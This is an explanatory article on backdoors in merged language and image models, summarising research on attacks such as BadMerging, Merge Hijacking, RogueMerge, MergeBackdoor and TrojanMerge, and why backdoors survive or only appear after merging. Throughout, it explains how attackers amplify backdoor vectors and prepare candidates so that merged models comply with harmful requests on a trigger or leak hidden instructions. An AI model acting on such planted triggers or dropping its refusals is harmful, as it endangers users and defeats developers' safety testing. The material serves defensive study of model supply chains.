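# Triggered backdoors in merged AI models: why they persist and how to detect them

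## Model merging and triggered backdoors

Model merging makes one AI model out of several. A developer takes models that other people have fine-tuned (trained further) for particular jobs and combines their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to its input. The merged model has some of the skills of each and needs no further training. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that appears only under a set condition, called the trigger, such as the presence of a certain phrase. Backdoors are a concern in merging because the models being merged often come from strangers.

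Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant that is better at refusing dangerous requests. They have OmniCoder-9B, a coding model fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B, and they download a second model, fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, that its uploader advertises as a safety specialist. The safety model refuses every harmful request they try. They merge the two, and the merged model also refuses every harmful request, except that it complies almost every time when a three-word nonsense phrase follows the request.

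Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this case in the laboratory in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, making the false safety model themselves. They put 120 harmful requests to the merged model, with and without the trigger phrase. The model complied with none of the requests without the phrase and 115 (95.83%) with it. The coding model was harmless, and the safety model on its own had refused every request, with or without the phrase.

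### How merging works

Both models in that merge descend from Qwen-3.5-9B, which makes it their base model: the pre-trained model that was the starting point for every model in the merge. The fine-tuned models that a developer is considering as ingredients are candidate models. Subtract the base model's weights from a candidate's weights and what remains is the candidate's task vector, τ, a record of everything that fine-tuning changed. The merging coefficient, λ, is the number by which the developer multiplies a task vector before adding it to the base. The merged model is then

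merged = base + Σ λᵢτᵢ

where the sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose a model has only two weights, though the arithmetic is the same for billions. The base model is (1.0, 2.0), the coding model is (1.4, 1.8) and the safety model is (0.9, 2.6). Subtracting the base weights gives task vectors of (+0.4, −0.2) for the coding model and (−0.1, +0.6) for the safety model. With a coefficient of 0.5 for each, the first merged weight is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 1.15, and the second is 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2.

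Simple averaging gives each of N candidates a coefficient of 1/N. Task Arithmetic also uses one coefficient for every candidate, but the developer chooses it. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the usual setting for image models, however many candidates there are. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 1.0. At 0.3, a candidate's changes, including any backdoor, are added at less than a third of their strength, while at 1.0 they are added in full. Some algorithms fit a separate coefficient to every layer.

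TIES edits the task vectors before it adds them. It first trims each one by setting the smaller changes to zero (the *Systematic Study* kept only the largest 10%). For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total change and merges only the changes with that sign. In the toy model, +0.4 outweighs −0.1 on the first weight and +0.6 outweighs −0.2 on the second, so TIES uses only the coding model's change for the first weight and only the safety model's change for the second.

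DARE randomly drops entries from each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops half of the entries, it doubles the others, so (+0.4, −0.2) might become (+0.8, 0). The developer then adds the thinned vectors as usual.

| Merge of the two toy candidates | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging (λ = 0.5) | 1.15 | 2.20 |
| Task Arithmetic (λ = 0.3) | 1.09 | 2.12 |
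| Task Arithmetic (λ = 1.0) | 1.30 | 2.40 |
| TIES (λ = 1.0, nothing trimmed) | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| DARE (λ = 0.5, a draw that drops both second entries) | 1.30 | 2.00 |

Merging works well only if the candidate models share a base model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this is partly because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. If the units are shuffled and their connections adjusted to match, the network computes exactly the same thing. Two networks with separate training histories therefore have unrelated orderings, and averaging them mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a common base keeps each unit in roughly its original role.

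Fine-tuning also moves the weights only a little, which limits how much loss (error on the task) averaging can add. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. Halving the distance between the models cuts this bound to a quarter. *Model Merging* (2026) accordingly drew all 27 models for one set of experiments from fine-tuned versions of a single base, Mistral-7B. Using a shared base also helps attackers, because anyone who wants their model included in other people's Qwen merges knows which base to start from, and its weights are public.

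### Why people merge, and how often

Merging is attractive mainly because it saves computation. It needs no training run and, in its simpler forms, no data. Running the merged model takes no more computation than running any one of the original models, whereas an ensemble has to run every model and combine their outputs. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. A toolkit called MergeKit lets people use the main merging algorithms without understanding them deeply.

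It is harder to say how many people merge models. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. Far more models are available as candidates for merging. Hugging Face (2026) counted a little over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models in March, and Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face figure of 151,448 from the summer of 2026, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Those totals include derivatives of every kind, such as plain fine-tunes and compressed copies, so they measure the supply of candidates rather than the number of merges.

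Merges are a small minority of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found merges considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. They are concentrated in language models, where *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found merging about 35 times more common than in computer vision. Merged language models also had, on average, 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of the models that descend from them. A bad merge's flaws can therefore spread to the models other developers build on it. All these counts are probably low, because fewer than 30% of the models on the site name a parent.

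### Backdoors and their triggers

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger, and published examples vary a good deal. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a rare word, "MG", to make a language model answer with one fixed word whatever the task. Zhang and colleagues attacked image classifiers with a pattern laid over part of the picture, which can make the model read a speed limit sign as a stop sign.

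Other triggers are events rather than typed words. Microsoft researchers showed in November 2026 that they could plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, a technique they named Lazarus. In one example, a change of date could activate the backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes another, in which an AI agent repairing a server worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script.

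A trigger can be invisible in the text. *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes MetaBackdoor, a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Once a conversation passed 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model produced a fake email call containing the conversation history in 75% of trials.

The type of trigger affects who can set off a backdoor. A nonsense phrase has to come from someone who knows it, either directly or through a document the model reads. An error message or a long conversation can occur during ordinary use, with no attacker present. Microsoft found while developing a backdoor scanner that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also work (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, 2026).

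All of these are research demonstrations. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it published the technique.

### Attack success rate, with and without the trigger

A merged model may also comply with harmful requests because the merge, or the fine-tuning before it, accidentally weakened its refusals. This weakening has no trigger and appears on plain harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test has a fair chance of catching it. A planted backdoor, by contrast, makes the model behave differently when the trigger is present.

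The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. It is most useful when reported both with and without the trigger, because one rate alone doesn't show whether the output depends on the trigger. In the Qwen merge, the rate was 0% without the trigger and 95.83% with it, close to the attacker's ideal of 0% and 100%.

The same attack was less well hidden on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. After a Task Arithmetic merge with a coding model, Chen and colleagues measured 10.83% without the trigger and 92.50% with it, compared with 2.50% and 6.67% for a merge that contained no planted model. The attack therefore weakened the merged model's refusals somewhat even without the trigger, and a careful tester might have noticed the rise from 2.50% to 10.83%. But the tester would have needed the comparison merge to see anything odd, because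 the Llama base model scored 8.33% on the same requests before any merging. The further rise of about 80 points appears only with the trigger phrase.

The experiments define success differently. Yuan and colleagues count a success when the model produces the fixed output, which is hard to dispute. Chen and colleagues judge whether an answer is harmful, mainly by checking for keywords, which is a cruder test. They also report judgments by a language model.

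Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the rate with the trigger present. Researchers know the trigger because they chose it, but a developer who has just downloaded a model does not, and so can measure only the rate without it, which was zero in the Qwen case.

### Who is involved, and what each can see

The uploader of a malicious candidate has complete control over how that model is made but almost no control over how it is used afterward. Both Yuan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the base model but not the other candidates, the merging algorithm or the coefficients the developer will choose. A backdoored model is inexpensive to make. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, put a backdoor into an openly downloadable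 model in about an hour for under $100.

The uploader may also be innocent, since an attacker who breaks into an account, a development pipeline or a storage system can alter the weights of somebody else's model. The models to be merged need not come from a public site either. Zhang and colleagues also consider companies that pool models they have each trained on private data, where one partner contributes a backdoored model.

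The hosting platform has the candidate's weights and can scan them, as Hugging Face increasingly does, but it examines each candidate alone, without knowing what it will be merged with. Chen and colleagues assume that the platform can detect backdoors but not remove them. The platform can also pass on the uploader's documentation. Laufer and colleagues found a model card (the page describing a model) for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues found no card for more than half. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the 67% figure is right, a card may contain little information, since the shortest in Laufer and colleagues' data is 11 characters long.

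The developer who merges the models has the most access. They have every candidate's weights, usually the base model's weights, and the merge recipe, and they have the merged model before anyone else does. They don't have the candidates' training data, and they don't know the trigger. The weights are also of limited help, because nobody can yet determine a model's full behaviour from its weights the way an engineer can analyse an ordinary program.

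The end user sees prompts and answers, and may not know that the model is a merge. If the model is an agent with access to files or a terminal, the user may not see the harmful step either.

### Merge-surviving and merge-activated backdoors

A merge-surviving backdoor works in the candidate model and still works after merging. For example, the backdoor triggered by the rare word "MG" worked in the model that Yuan and colleagues prepared for upload, and still worked after they merged that model with clean ones. A merge-activated backdoor, like the one in the false safety model, is inactive in each candidate even when the trigger is present, and works only after merging.

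A platform's scan of the candidate model could find a merge-surviving backdoor, because the right trigger already produces the bad behaviour there. If the backdoor is merge-activated, the candidate refuses even when given the correct trigger. The bad behaviour first appears in the merged model, which the platform that passed the candidate may never see.

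## Why a backdoor can survive merging

Merging destroys most ordinary backdoors as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. They put a conventional backdoor in a classifier for 100 kinds of everyday object, so that adding a small patch to any picture made the classifier assign it to a class the attacker had chosen. They then used Task Arithmetic to merge this classifier with five clean ones, for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The attack success rate, which is the share of patched pictures assigned to the attacker's class, fell from 100% before merging to 4.99% after. With four other merging algorithms, it fell to between 1.2% and 3.8%.

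The same paper describes a backdoor that still worked 98% of the time after the same merge. The reason the conventional backdoor failed helps explain how this is possible.

### Dilution

The merging coefficient scales down the candidate's whole task vector, which weakens both its useful skills and any backdoor. The base model already has some of the useful skills, since CLIP labelled 59% of the clean test pictures correctly before any fine-tuning, and the merged model only had to improve on that. But the base model has never learned to associate the patch with the attacker's class, so a conventional backdoor depends entirely on the scaled-down task vector.

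A toy example shows the effect. Give the attacker's target output a score on triggered inputs, and say that the backdoor fires when the score is above zero. Suppose the score is −1 in the base model and the backdoor adds 4 at full strength. After merging with coefficient λ, the score is

−1 + 4λ

which is positive only if λ is greater than 0.25.

| What the developer runs | λ | Target's score | Does the backdoor fire? |
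|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoored candidate alone | 1.00 | +3.00 | Yes |
| Average of two models | 0.50 | +1.00 | Yes |
| Average of three models | 0.33 | +0.33 | Yes |
| Average of five models | 0.20 | −0.20 | No |

Averaging four models puts the toy score exactly on the threshold. Adding clean models to an average weakens the backdoor only because it lowers λ. Under Task Arithmetic with λ fixed at 0.3, the toy score stays at +0.2 however many clean models the developer adds. So a developer can't assume that a malicious candidate is harmless because it is one of many.

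The threshold of 0.25 is invented. In a real model, each input has its own threshold. Some pictures already look a little like the target class, so a small shift toward that class is enough to change the model's prediction. The attack success rate therefore declines gradually instead of dropping to zero all at once. In the six-task merge, a coefficient of 0.3 was too small for the backdoor to work on about 95% of the patched pictures.

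Zhang and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of the patched pictures. At a coefficient of 1, the representations clustered in the region for the attacker's class. As the coefficient shrank, they spread out, each moving back toward the region that matched its picture's actual content.

### Working at both small and large coefficients

The attacker doesn't choose the coefficient, so a reliable backdoor has to work at any value the developer might pick. Suppose the triggered input in the toy example scores +0.5 when λ is 0 and +3 when λ is 1. The score changes linearly with λ, so it stays positive in between, and no amount of dilution stops the backdoor.

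When λ = 0, the malicious candidate contributes nothing, so the trigger has to work on a model made only of the base and the clean candidates. This is possible because image models have weaknesses that nobody planted, and certain patterns push them toward a particular answer regardless of what else is in the picture. When λ = 1, the malicious candidate's changes dominate, so a planted association between the trigger and the target is enough.

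Zhang and colleagues tested backdoors that meet only one of the two conditions. The table gives attack success rates in percent. RegMean and AdaMerging are merging algorithms that calculate their coefficients from sample data.

| Type of backdoor | Candidate alone | Task Arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 3.77 |
| Built for small coefficients only | 0.45 | 18.20 | 52.27 | 42.17 | 23.22 |
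| Built for large coefficients only | 100 | 21.76 | 5.24 | 2.90 | 7.85 |
| Built for both | 100 | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 |

Under Task Arithmetic, meeting one condition gives roughly 20% and meeting both gives 98%, far more than the sum of the two partial results. The toy example suggests why. If the score is negative at either end of the line, it must cross zero somewhere, and for most pictures the developer's coefficient falls on the wrong side of that crossing.

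The 52% under TIES fits the same account, though it looks like an exception. Zhang and colleagues explain that TIES and RegMean keep the merged model closer to the base model. A trigger that exploits the base model's weaknesses therefore works better after those merges, while a backdoor that depends on the candidate's changes works worse. The same trigger worked on only 0.45% of pictures in the candidate alone, so fine-tuning had nearly removed the weakness and merging partly restored it.

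A real network's output does not change linearly with the merging coefficient. Some pictures produced the target output at both ends of the coefficient's range but the correct answer at 0.3, and the attack needed an extra measure to work on them. Larger models were also somewhat harder to attack. The success rate was about 8 to 10 percentage points lower on a CLIP model with three times as many parameters.

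### Why the other models don't cancel it

Merging dilutes a backdoor and also adds the other candidates' task vectors to the weights. In practice, these vectors mostly change the weights in directions unrelated to the backdoor, though in principle they could counteract it.

The usual measure of this is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The coding and safety models in the earlier two-weight example have a cosine similarity of about −0.59, because changes to the same two weights almost inevitably interfere with each other. Real models have millions or billions of weights, and Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between task vectors from different image tasks. At that similarity, a clean task vector as long as the attacker's would move the merged model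 only about 4% as far along the attacker's direction as the attacker's own vector does.

Merging is useful because task vectors interfere only weakly with one another, so the merged model keeps the skills of the original models. A merging algorithm cannot distinguish a planted skill from a legitimate one, so whatever preserves legitimate skills also preserves a backdoor.

The backdoor's success rate fell as more tasks were merged, from 100% with two tasks to 99.89% with four, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. Dilution can't explain this decline, because the coefficient was the same in each merge. Small interferences from the clean models must have added up, but eight tasks were still far too few to remove the backdoor.

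The backdoor also doesn't have to target the task that the attacker's model was made for. Zhang and colleagues put a backdoor in the everyday-object classifier that targeted car classification, a task handled by another contributor's model. After merging, the model classified patched pictures of other cars as an Acura RL between 89% and 96% of the time, depending on the merging algorithm. So a developer who distrusts one candidate can't contain the risk by ignoring the merged model's answers on that candidate's specialty.

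### Amplification and its cost

An attacker can also strengthen the backdoor before the merge. In the toy example, doubling the backdoor's contribution from 4λ to 8λ lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.125, so the backdoor survives when seven models are averaged.

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took up this idea because the BadMerging attack depended on compute-intensive training. Many people now fine-tune large models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When the attacker used LoRA, BadMerging's success rate fell from about 99% to between 47% and 59% on the attacker's own task, and from 98% to between 30% and 42% on another contributor's task. The likely cause is that LoRA changes the model less. The malicious model for the attacker's own task was a distance of 129 from the base model after full fine-tuning,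 measured across all its weights, but only between 4 and 8 after LoRA.

LoBAM compensates by amplifying the part of the candidate's changes that carries the backdoor. In Yin and colleagues' own image tests, this restored the attack's success rate to over 98%, while the next best attack reached at most 57%.

Amplification can also reduce the merged model's accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM on a language model, Llama-3-8B, by merging three models fine-tuned for short classification tasks. With weaker amplification, the backdoor succeeded only 0.4% of the time under Task Arithmetic. With stronger amplification, it worked every time, but the merged model's accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same fell to 50.6%, about the same as guessing, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge. Accuracy at recognising hate speech fell from 85.8% to 60.8%.

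The malicious candidate did even worse before merging, scoring 6% on its own advertised task with weaker amplification and 0% with stronger. Nobody who tried the model first would have merged it. These figures may understate LoBAM's performance, because Yuan and colleagues were testing a rival method outside the image models it was designed for. But a second group found the same weakness in the *RogueMerge* experiments described below, where the LoBAM candidate with a backdoor performed at 71% of the base model's level on its own task, compared with 226% for a clean candidate.

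### Merge Hijacking

Merge Hijacking, an attack designed by Yuan and colleagues, also amplifies the backdoor but aims to avoid damaging the candidate model. It tries to amplify only the changes that matter to the backdoor, then restores the candidate's performance on its advertised task.

Yuan and colleagues merged the malicious candidate with two clean ones and tested four algorithms. The backdoor's success rate was 100% under Task Arithmetic on all three tasks and between 94% and 97% under DARE and a related method, DELLA. It was about 92% under Model Breadcrumbs, which also thins out the task vectors before adding them. Under Task Arithmetic, accuracy on the sentence-comparison task was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for the clean merge, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by a point or less. A conventional backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% in the same merges. BadMerging had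 a success rate of 0% even before merging, which the researchers attribute to its design for a different kind of network.

The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of tasks increased from two to six. The backdoor also survived when the clean models in the merge came from other people, including a mathematics model from NVIDIA.

A further experiment varied the malicious candidate's weight in a three-model merge. When the weight was very small, the backdoor failed, but the merged model also performed close to chance on the task the candidate was meant to contribute. At a weight of 0.2, well below an equal third, the backdoor already had a high success rate. Dilution is therefore an awkward defense, because a weight low enough to remove the backdoor may also remove the candidate's useful contribution.

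Merge Hijacking only partly avoided the trade-off. At the strongest amplification Yuan and colleagues tried, accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question dropped from 84.6% to 69.8%. The attack's success also depended on the trigger. A rare word worked every time, a whole sentence about 87% of the time, and an unusual character a little over half the time.

These results concern an easy behaviour, answering with a single fixed word, mostly in tasks where the normal answer was also very short. The exception was the merge with NVIDIA's model, which Yuan and colleagues also tested on mathematics problems that require several steps of reasoning.

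### Longer answers and larger tests

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so small errors introduced by merging can accumulate. Suppose a merged model is 90% likely to produce each token of the attacker's text. It will produce a one-token text correctly 90% of the time, but a ten-token text only about 35% of the time.

*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as BadMerging, argues that earlier attacks fail on language models for this reason. Its attack prepares the malicious candidate for a range of possible merges, including unfavourable ones, so that it doesn't depend on a particular coefficient or set of partners.

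They tested it on over 170 merged models with six merging algorithms. The standard merge combined four models fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medical questions. They tested four threats. One was a backdoor in the usual sense, in which a trigger word made the model output a fixed web address. The other three made the merged model more vulnerable to existing attacks: jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is working on) and extraction of the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot. They added a safety model to the merge for the jailbreaking tests, to make the attack harder.

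The table shows success rates (%), averaged over four of the algorithms. Familiar prompts resemble those the attacker prepared for, and unfamiliar ones come from other sources or tasks.

| Threat | Prompts | Clean merge | Best earlier attack | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Familiar | 0 | 22.5 | 100 |
| Backdoor | Unfamiliar | 0 | 51.9 | 99.3 |
| Jailbreaking | Familiar | 2 | 18.5 | 77.3 |
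| Jailbreaking | Unfamiliar | 27 | 53.5 | 68.3 |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | Familiar | 7.8 | 39.8 | 78 |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | Unfamiliar | 8 | 39.4 | 78.9 |
| Prompt injection | Familiar | 29.5 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| Prompt injection | Unfamiliar | 34.6 | 44.4 | 47.3 |

The backdoor result is the clearest. The prompt injection result is weak, only three to five points above the best earlier attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which often fails at the injected task even when it attempts it. The success rate rose to about 57% on the more capable Qwen-2.5-7B, but a clean merge of Qwen models was also more vulnerable on unfamiliar prompts.

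The other three threats in this test need no secret trigger, so they are not strictly backdoors. Zhang and colleagues also made triggered versions of them. With the trigger present, these versions' success rates stayed within about four points of the originals'. The candidate can therefore carry a triggered behaviour much more complicated than printing a web address.

The RogueMerge backdoor also worked on other base models, though less uniformly, with success rates of 100% on IBM's Granite-3.3-8B and 79% on Qwen3. It still worked when the base models differed. When Zhang and colleagues merged a candidate made for the original Llama-3 with models fine-tuned from a version further trained on astronomy, the backdoor worked 84.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% when the bases matched.

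Adding models to the merge weakened the attack on refusals, with jailbreaking success falling from 88% to 63.8% as the merge grew to five tasks. Success also fell somewhat with smaller merging coefficients, but the attack remained effective between 0.25 and 0.4, the range Zhang and colleagues consider practical. They consider 0.1 unrealistic because the candidate model would contribute too little to be worth merging. This agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found when they varied the shares.

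Merge Hijacking had a success rate of over 90% in Yuan and colleagues' tests, but 0% in these four-model merges under every algorithm in the main comparison. Backdoors planted by conventional fine-tuning also scored 0%. Both kinds of backdoor had worked perfectly in the candidate model before merging.

Accumulating errors may well be the explanation, since a web address takes several tokens and Merge Hijacking's original output was one word. But the two experiments also differ in other ways. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned each clean model on 500 examples of a short classification task, while Zhang and colleagues used 20,000 examples of more demanding work, which probably changed the weights more. Zhang and colleagues also merged one more model. And researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to tune an old one for its best results. It is safest to treat a success rate from one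 set of merges as weak evidence about another set, even for the same attack.

### When the backdoor has to produce harmful answers

Chen and colleagues tested this in a more controlled way. They adapted Merge Hijacking so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, which requires a different answer each time. They then merged this model with a coding model in one experiment, and with both the coding model and a multilingual model in a second. The table shows the percentage of 120 requests that the merged model complied with when the trigger was present.

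| Base model and merge | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, two models | 93.33 | 92.50 | 72.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three models | 6.67 | 91.67 | 5.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, two models | 86.67 | 89.17 | 82.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, three models | 0.83 | 91.67 | 0.00 |

Under Task Arithmetic, adding one more clean model removed the backdoor. The merged model still complied with 6.67% of the triggered requests, but a three-model Llama merge with no malicious candidate complied with 5.83%, so the remaining compliance is hardly evidence of a backdoor. The same happened under DARE. Under TIES, adding the third model made almost no difference.

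A possible reason, inferred from how TIES works, is that an amplified backdoor may consist largely of unusually big changes. Such changes tend to survive the trimming and decide the sign, and TIES then drops the clean models' opposing changes. Task Arithmetic keeps those opposing changes in the sum. This doesn't make TIES riskier in general, since the conventional image backdoor succeeded slightly less often under TIES (1.98%) than under Task Arithmetic (4.99%).

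One two-model merge made the backdoor harder to detect. Before merging, the Llama version of the adapted candidate complied with 61.67% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so a simple safety test would have exposed it. After a Task Arithmetic merge with the coding model, the merged model complied with 1.67% without the trigger and 93.33% with it. Someone who tested only the merged model, without the trigger, would have seen it refuse nearly every harmful request and missed the backdoor.

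These results cover one attack and a handful of partner models, and the numbers would probably change with different partners. But they show that a developer can't use the number of merged models alone to predict whether a backdoor will survive, since the same three Llama models gave 7% or 92% depending on the merging algorithm.

### The backdoor as a vector

The experiments so far treat the malicious candidate as one object. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, split it into its useful and harmful parts. They fine-tune two models for the same task, one clean and one with a backdoor, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. The remainder is the backdoor vector. The malicious candidate's task vector is then the sum of a clean task vector and the backdoor vector, which gives, for Task Arithmetic or simple averaging,

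merged model = clean merge + λ × backdoor vector

where λ is the malicious candidate's coefficient. In terms of weights this is exact. The merged model is the one the developer would have got from an honest version of the candidate, plus a scaled copy of the backdoor. How the model behaves as λ changes is still a question for experiment, because a network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights. The formula also fails for TIES, where the trimming and the choice of signs depend on all the candidates together.

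This separation lets researchers study a backdoor without the skill that accompanies it. When Pawlak and colleagues added more of a backdoor vector to a clean image model, the attack success rate rose steeply while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed about the same. Adding a second backdoor vector strengthened the first, especially when the two differed only in the position of the patch or the random starting point of training. The effect was weaker when the two had different target classes or tasks. Two malicious candidates in one merge could therefore be worse than either alone, at least if their makers used similar methods.

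Backdoor vectors from BadMerging are more similar in direction than those from conventional attacks. Vectors from conventional attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 to 0.47 with one another, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.60 to 0.72 for BadMerging. The BadMerging vectors were also more similar than task vectors for the same task, which averaged 0.54 to 0.56. According to Pawlak and colleagues, BadMerging backdoors are so similar because they all exploit weaknesses in the same base model.

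They call a trigger inherent if it exploits such a weakness and injected if it is an arbitrary pattern that only the malicious candidate has learned. To compare the two, they merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task, at a coefficient of 0.1. This is a harsher test than the six-task merge because the coefficient is a third as large and all nine clean models are good at classifying the pictures the attacker wants the merged model to get wrong.

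| Backdoor in a ten-model merge | Everyday objects (CIFAR100), % | Photographs (ImageNet100), % |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, injected trigger | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Several injected backdoors combined | 12 | 29 |
| BadMerging, inherent trigger | 27 | 84 |
| Several inherent backdoors combined | 97 | 100 |

BadMerging, which had survived the six-task merge 98% of the time, survived only 27% of the time here on the same set of everyday objects. Results also varied between runs, by about 12 percentage points either way for the 27% figure. Combining several versions of the backdoor before uploading the model brought the success rate back up to 97%. With this change, even conventional backdoors occasionally survived, which they had not done before.

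The meaning of "survival" depends on whether a backdoor's trigger is injected or inherent. An injected backdoor exists only in the malicious candidate's weights, so dilution weakens it and, in principle, subtracting the right vector would remove it. An inherent trigger depends much less on the candidate. Pawlak and colleagues found that inherent triggers still worked in merges made entirely of clean models, while injected triggers had no effect. For an image model, repeating the merge without the malicious candidate would therefore remove an injected backdoor, but the new model might still respond to an inherent trigger. The experiments cover only image models and leave open whether language models behave the same way.

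## Models that pass alone and misbehave after merging

The backdoors described so far already work in the candidate model, so a good enough test of the candidate could in principle find them. A merge-activated backdoor works only in the new weights that merging produces, so testing the candidate's behaviour cannot reveal it.

The toy score used earlier shows how two models that are safe alone can produce an unsafe merge. The attacker's target output again scores −1 in the base model, and the backdoor fires when the score is above zero. Suppose each of two candidate models has a task vector that adds 0.7. Either model alone scores −0.3, so the backdoor doesn't fire. If the developer adds both task vectors at full strength, the score is −1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = +0.4, and the backdoor fires.

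Simple averaging would be safe in this toy example, because the average of two negative scores is negative. It isn't guaranteed to be safe in real networks, because their outputs don't change in proportion to their weights. The attacks below can work under averaging too.

A hosting platform can't fix this by testing every combination in advance, because there are too many. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, considers a repository of 10,000 components, which has about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion possible sets of three. Developers could merge each of these using various algorithms and coefficients. A developer's job is much easier because they only need to test the merge they use.

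### MergeBackdoor: several prepared models

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called MergeBackdoor. The attacker prepares several models that each do their advertised job and ignore the trigger, but the backdoor appears when a developer merges them. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues compare this to "mentos and coke", which are harmless until combined, and contrast it with "beer and sewage", where one bad ingredient spoils the mixture.

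They tested ViT, which classifies images; BERT, which classifies text; and two large language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. Six of the 12 datasets contained images (CIFAR10, MNIST, EuroSAT, GTSRB, Weather and MLBD), including handwritten digits, traffic signs and mango leaves. The other six contained text (IMDb, AG News, WOS, MATCC, SST-2 and Banking), including film reviews, news and bank customers' questions.

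Before merging, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than random guessing would, about 10% of the time for the ten classes of CIFAR10. After merging, it did so nearly 100% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on clean inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after the merge, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack worked under simple averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE. When the researchers varied the merge settings, the backdoor kept working wherever the merged model still performed its ordinary tasks well.

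The attacker's main difficulty is getting the developer to choose the right models. The attack needs more than one prepared model in the same merge, but the attacker doesn't have to control every model, since the backdoor survived when Wang and colleagues added clean ones. Chen and colleagues slightly overstate the requirement when they call the attack less realistic than their own because it assumes control of the whole merge. Ding suggests that an uploader could improve the odds by presenting the components as a matching set and recommending in the documentation that people use them together. Several candidates from one uploader therefore deserve more suspicion than the same number from unrelated sources, although an attacker can open several accounts.

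### TrojanMerge: two prepared models and no trigger

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack that needs two prepared models. Once merged, the model stops refusing harmful requests. No trigger is involved, so the attack is related to backdoors but isn't strictly one.

Li and colleagues altered a chat model and an instruction-following model in each of three language model families, then merged each pair. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests.

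| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Chat model, prepared | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Instruction model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Instruction model, prepared | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Merge of the two originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Merge of the two prepared models | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

The figures in the last row are close to a worst case, because Li and colleagues searched for the merge settings that produced the highest rate of harmful answers, except where they specify the settings. With a merging coefficient of 0.4, the Llama 3 merge gave harmful answers only 20% of the time, and the rate rose steeply at around 0.6. The attack was also weaker when the models contributed unequally. When one Mistral model contributed 90% of the merge and the other 10%, the rate of harmful answers fell to 46.9%.

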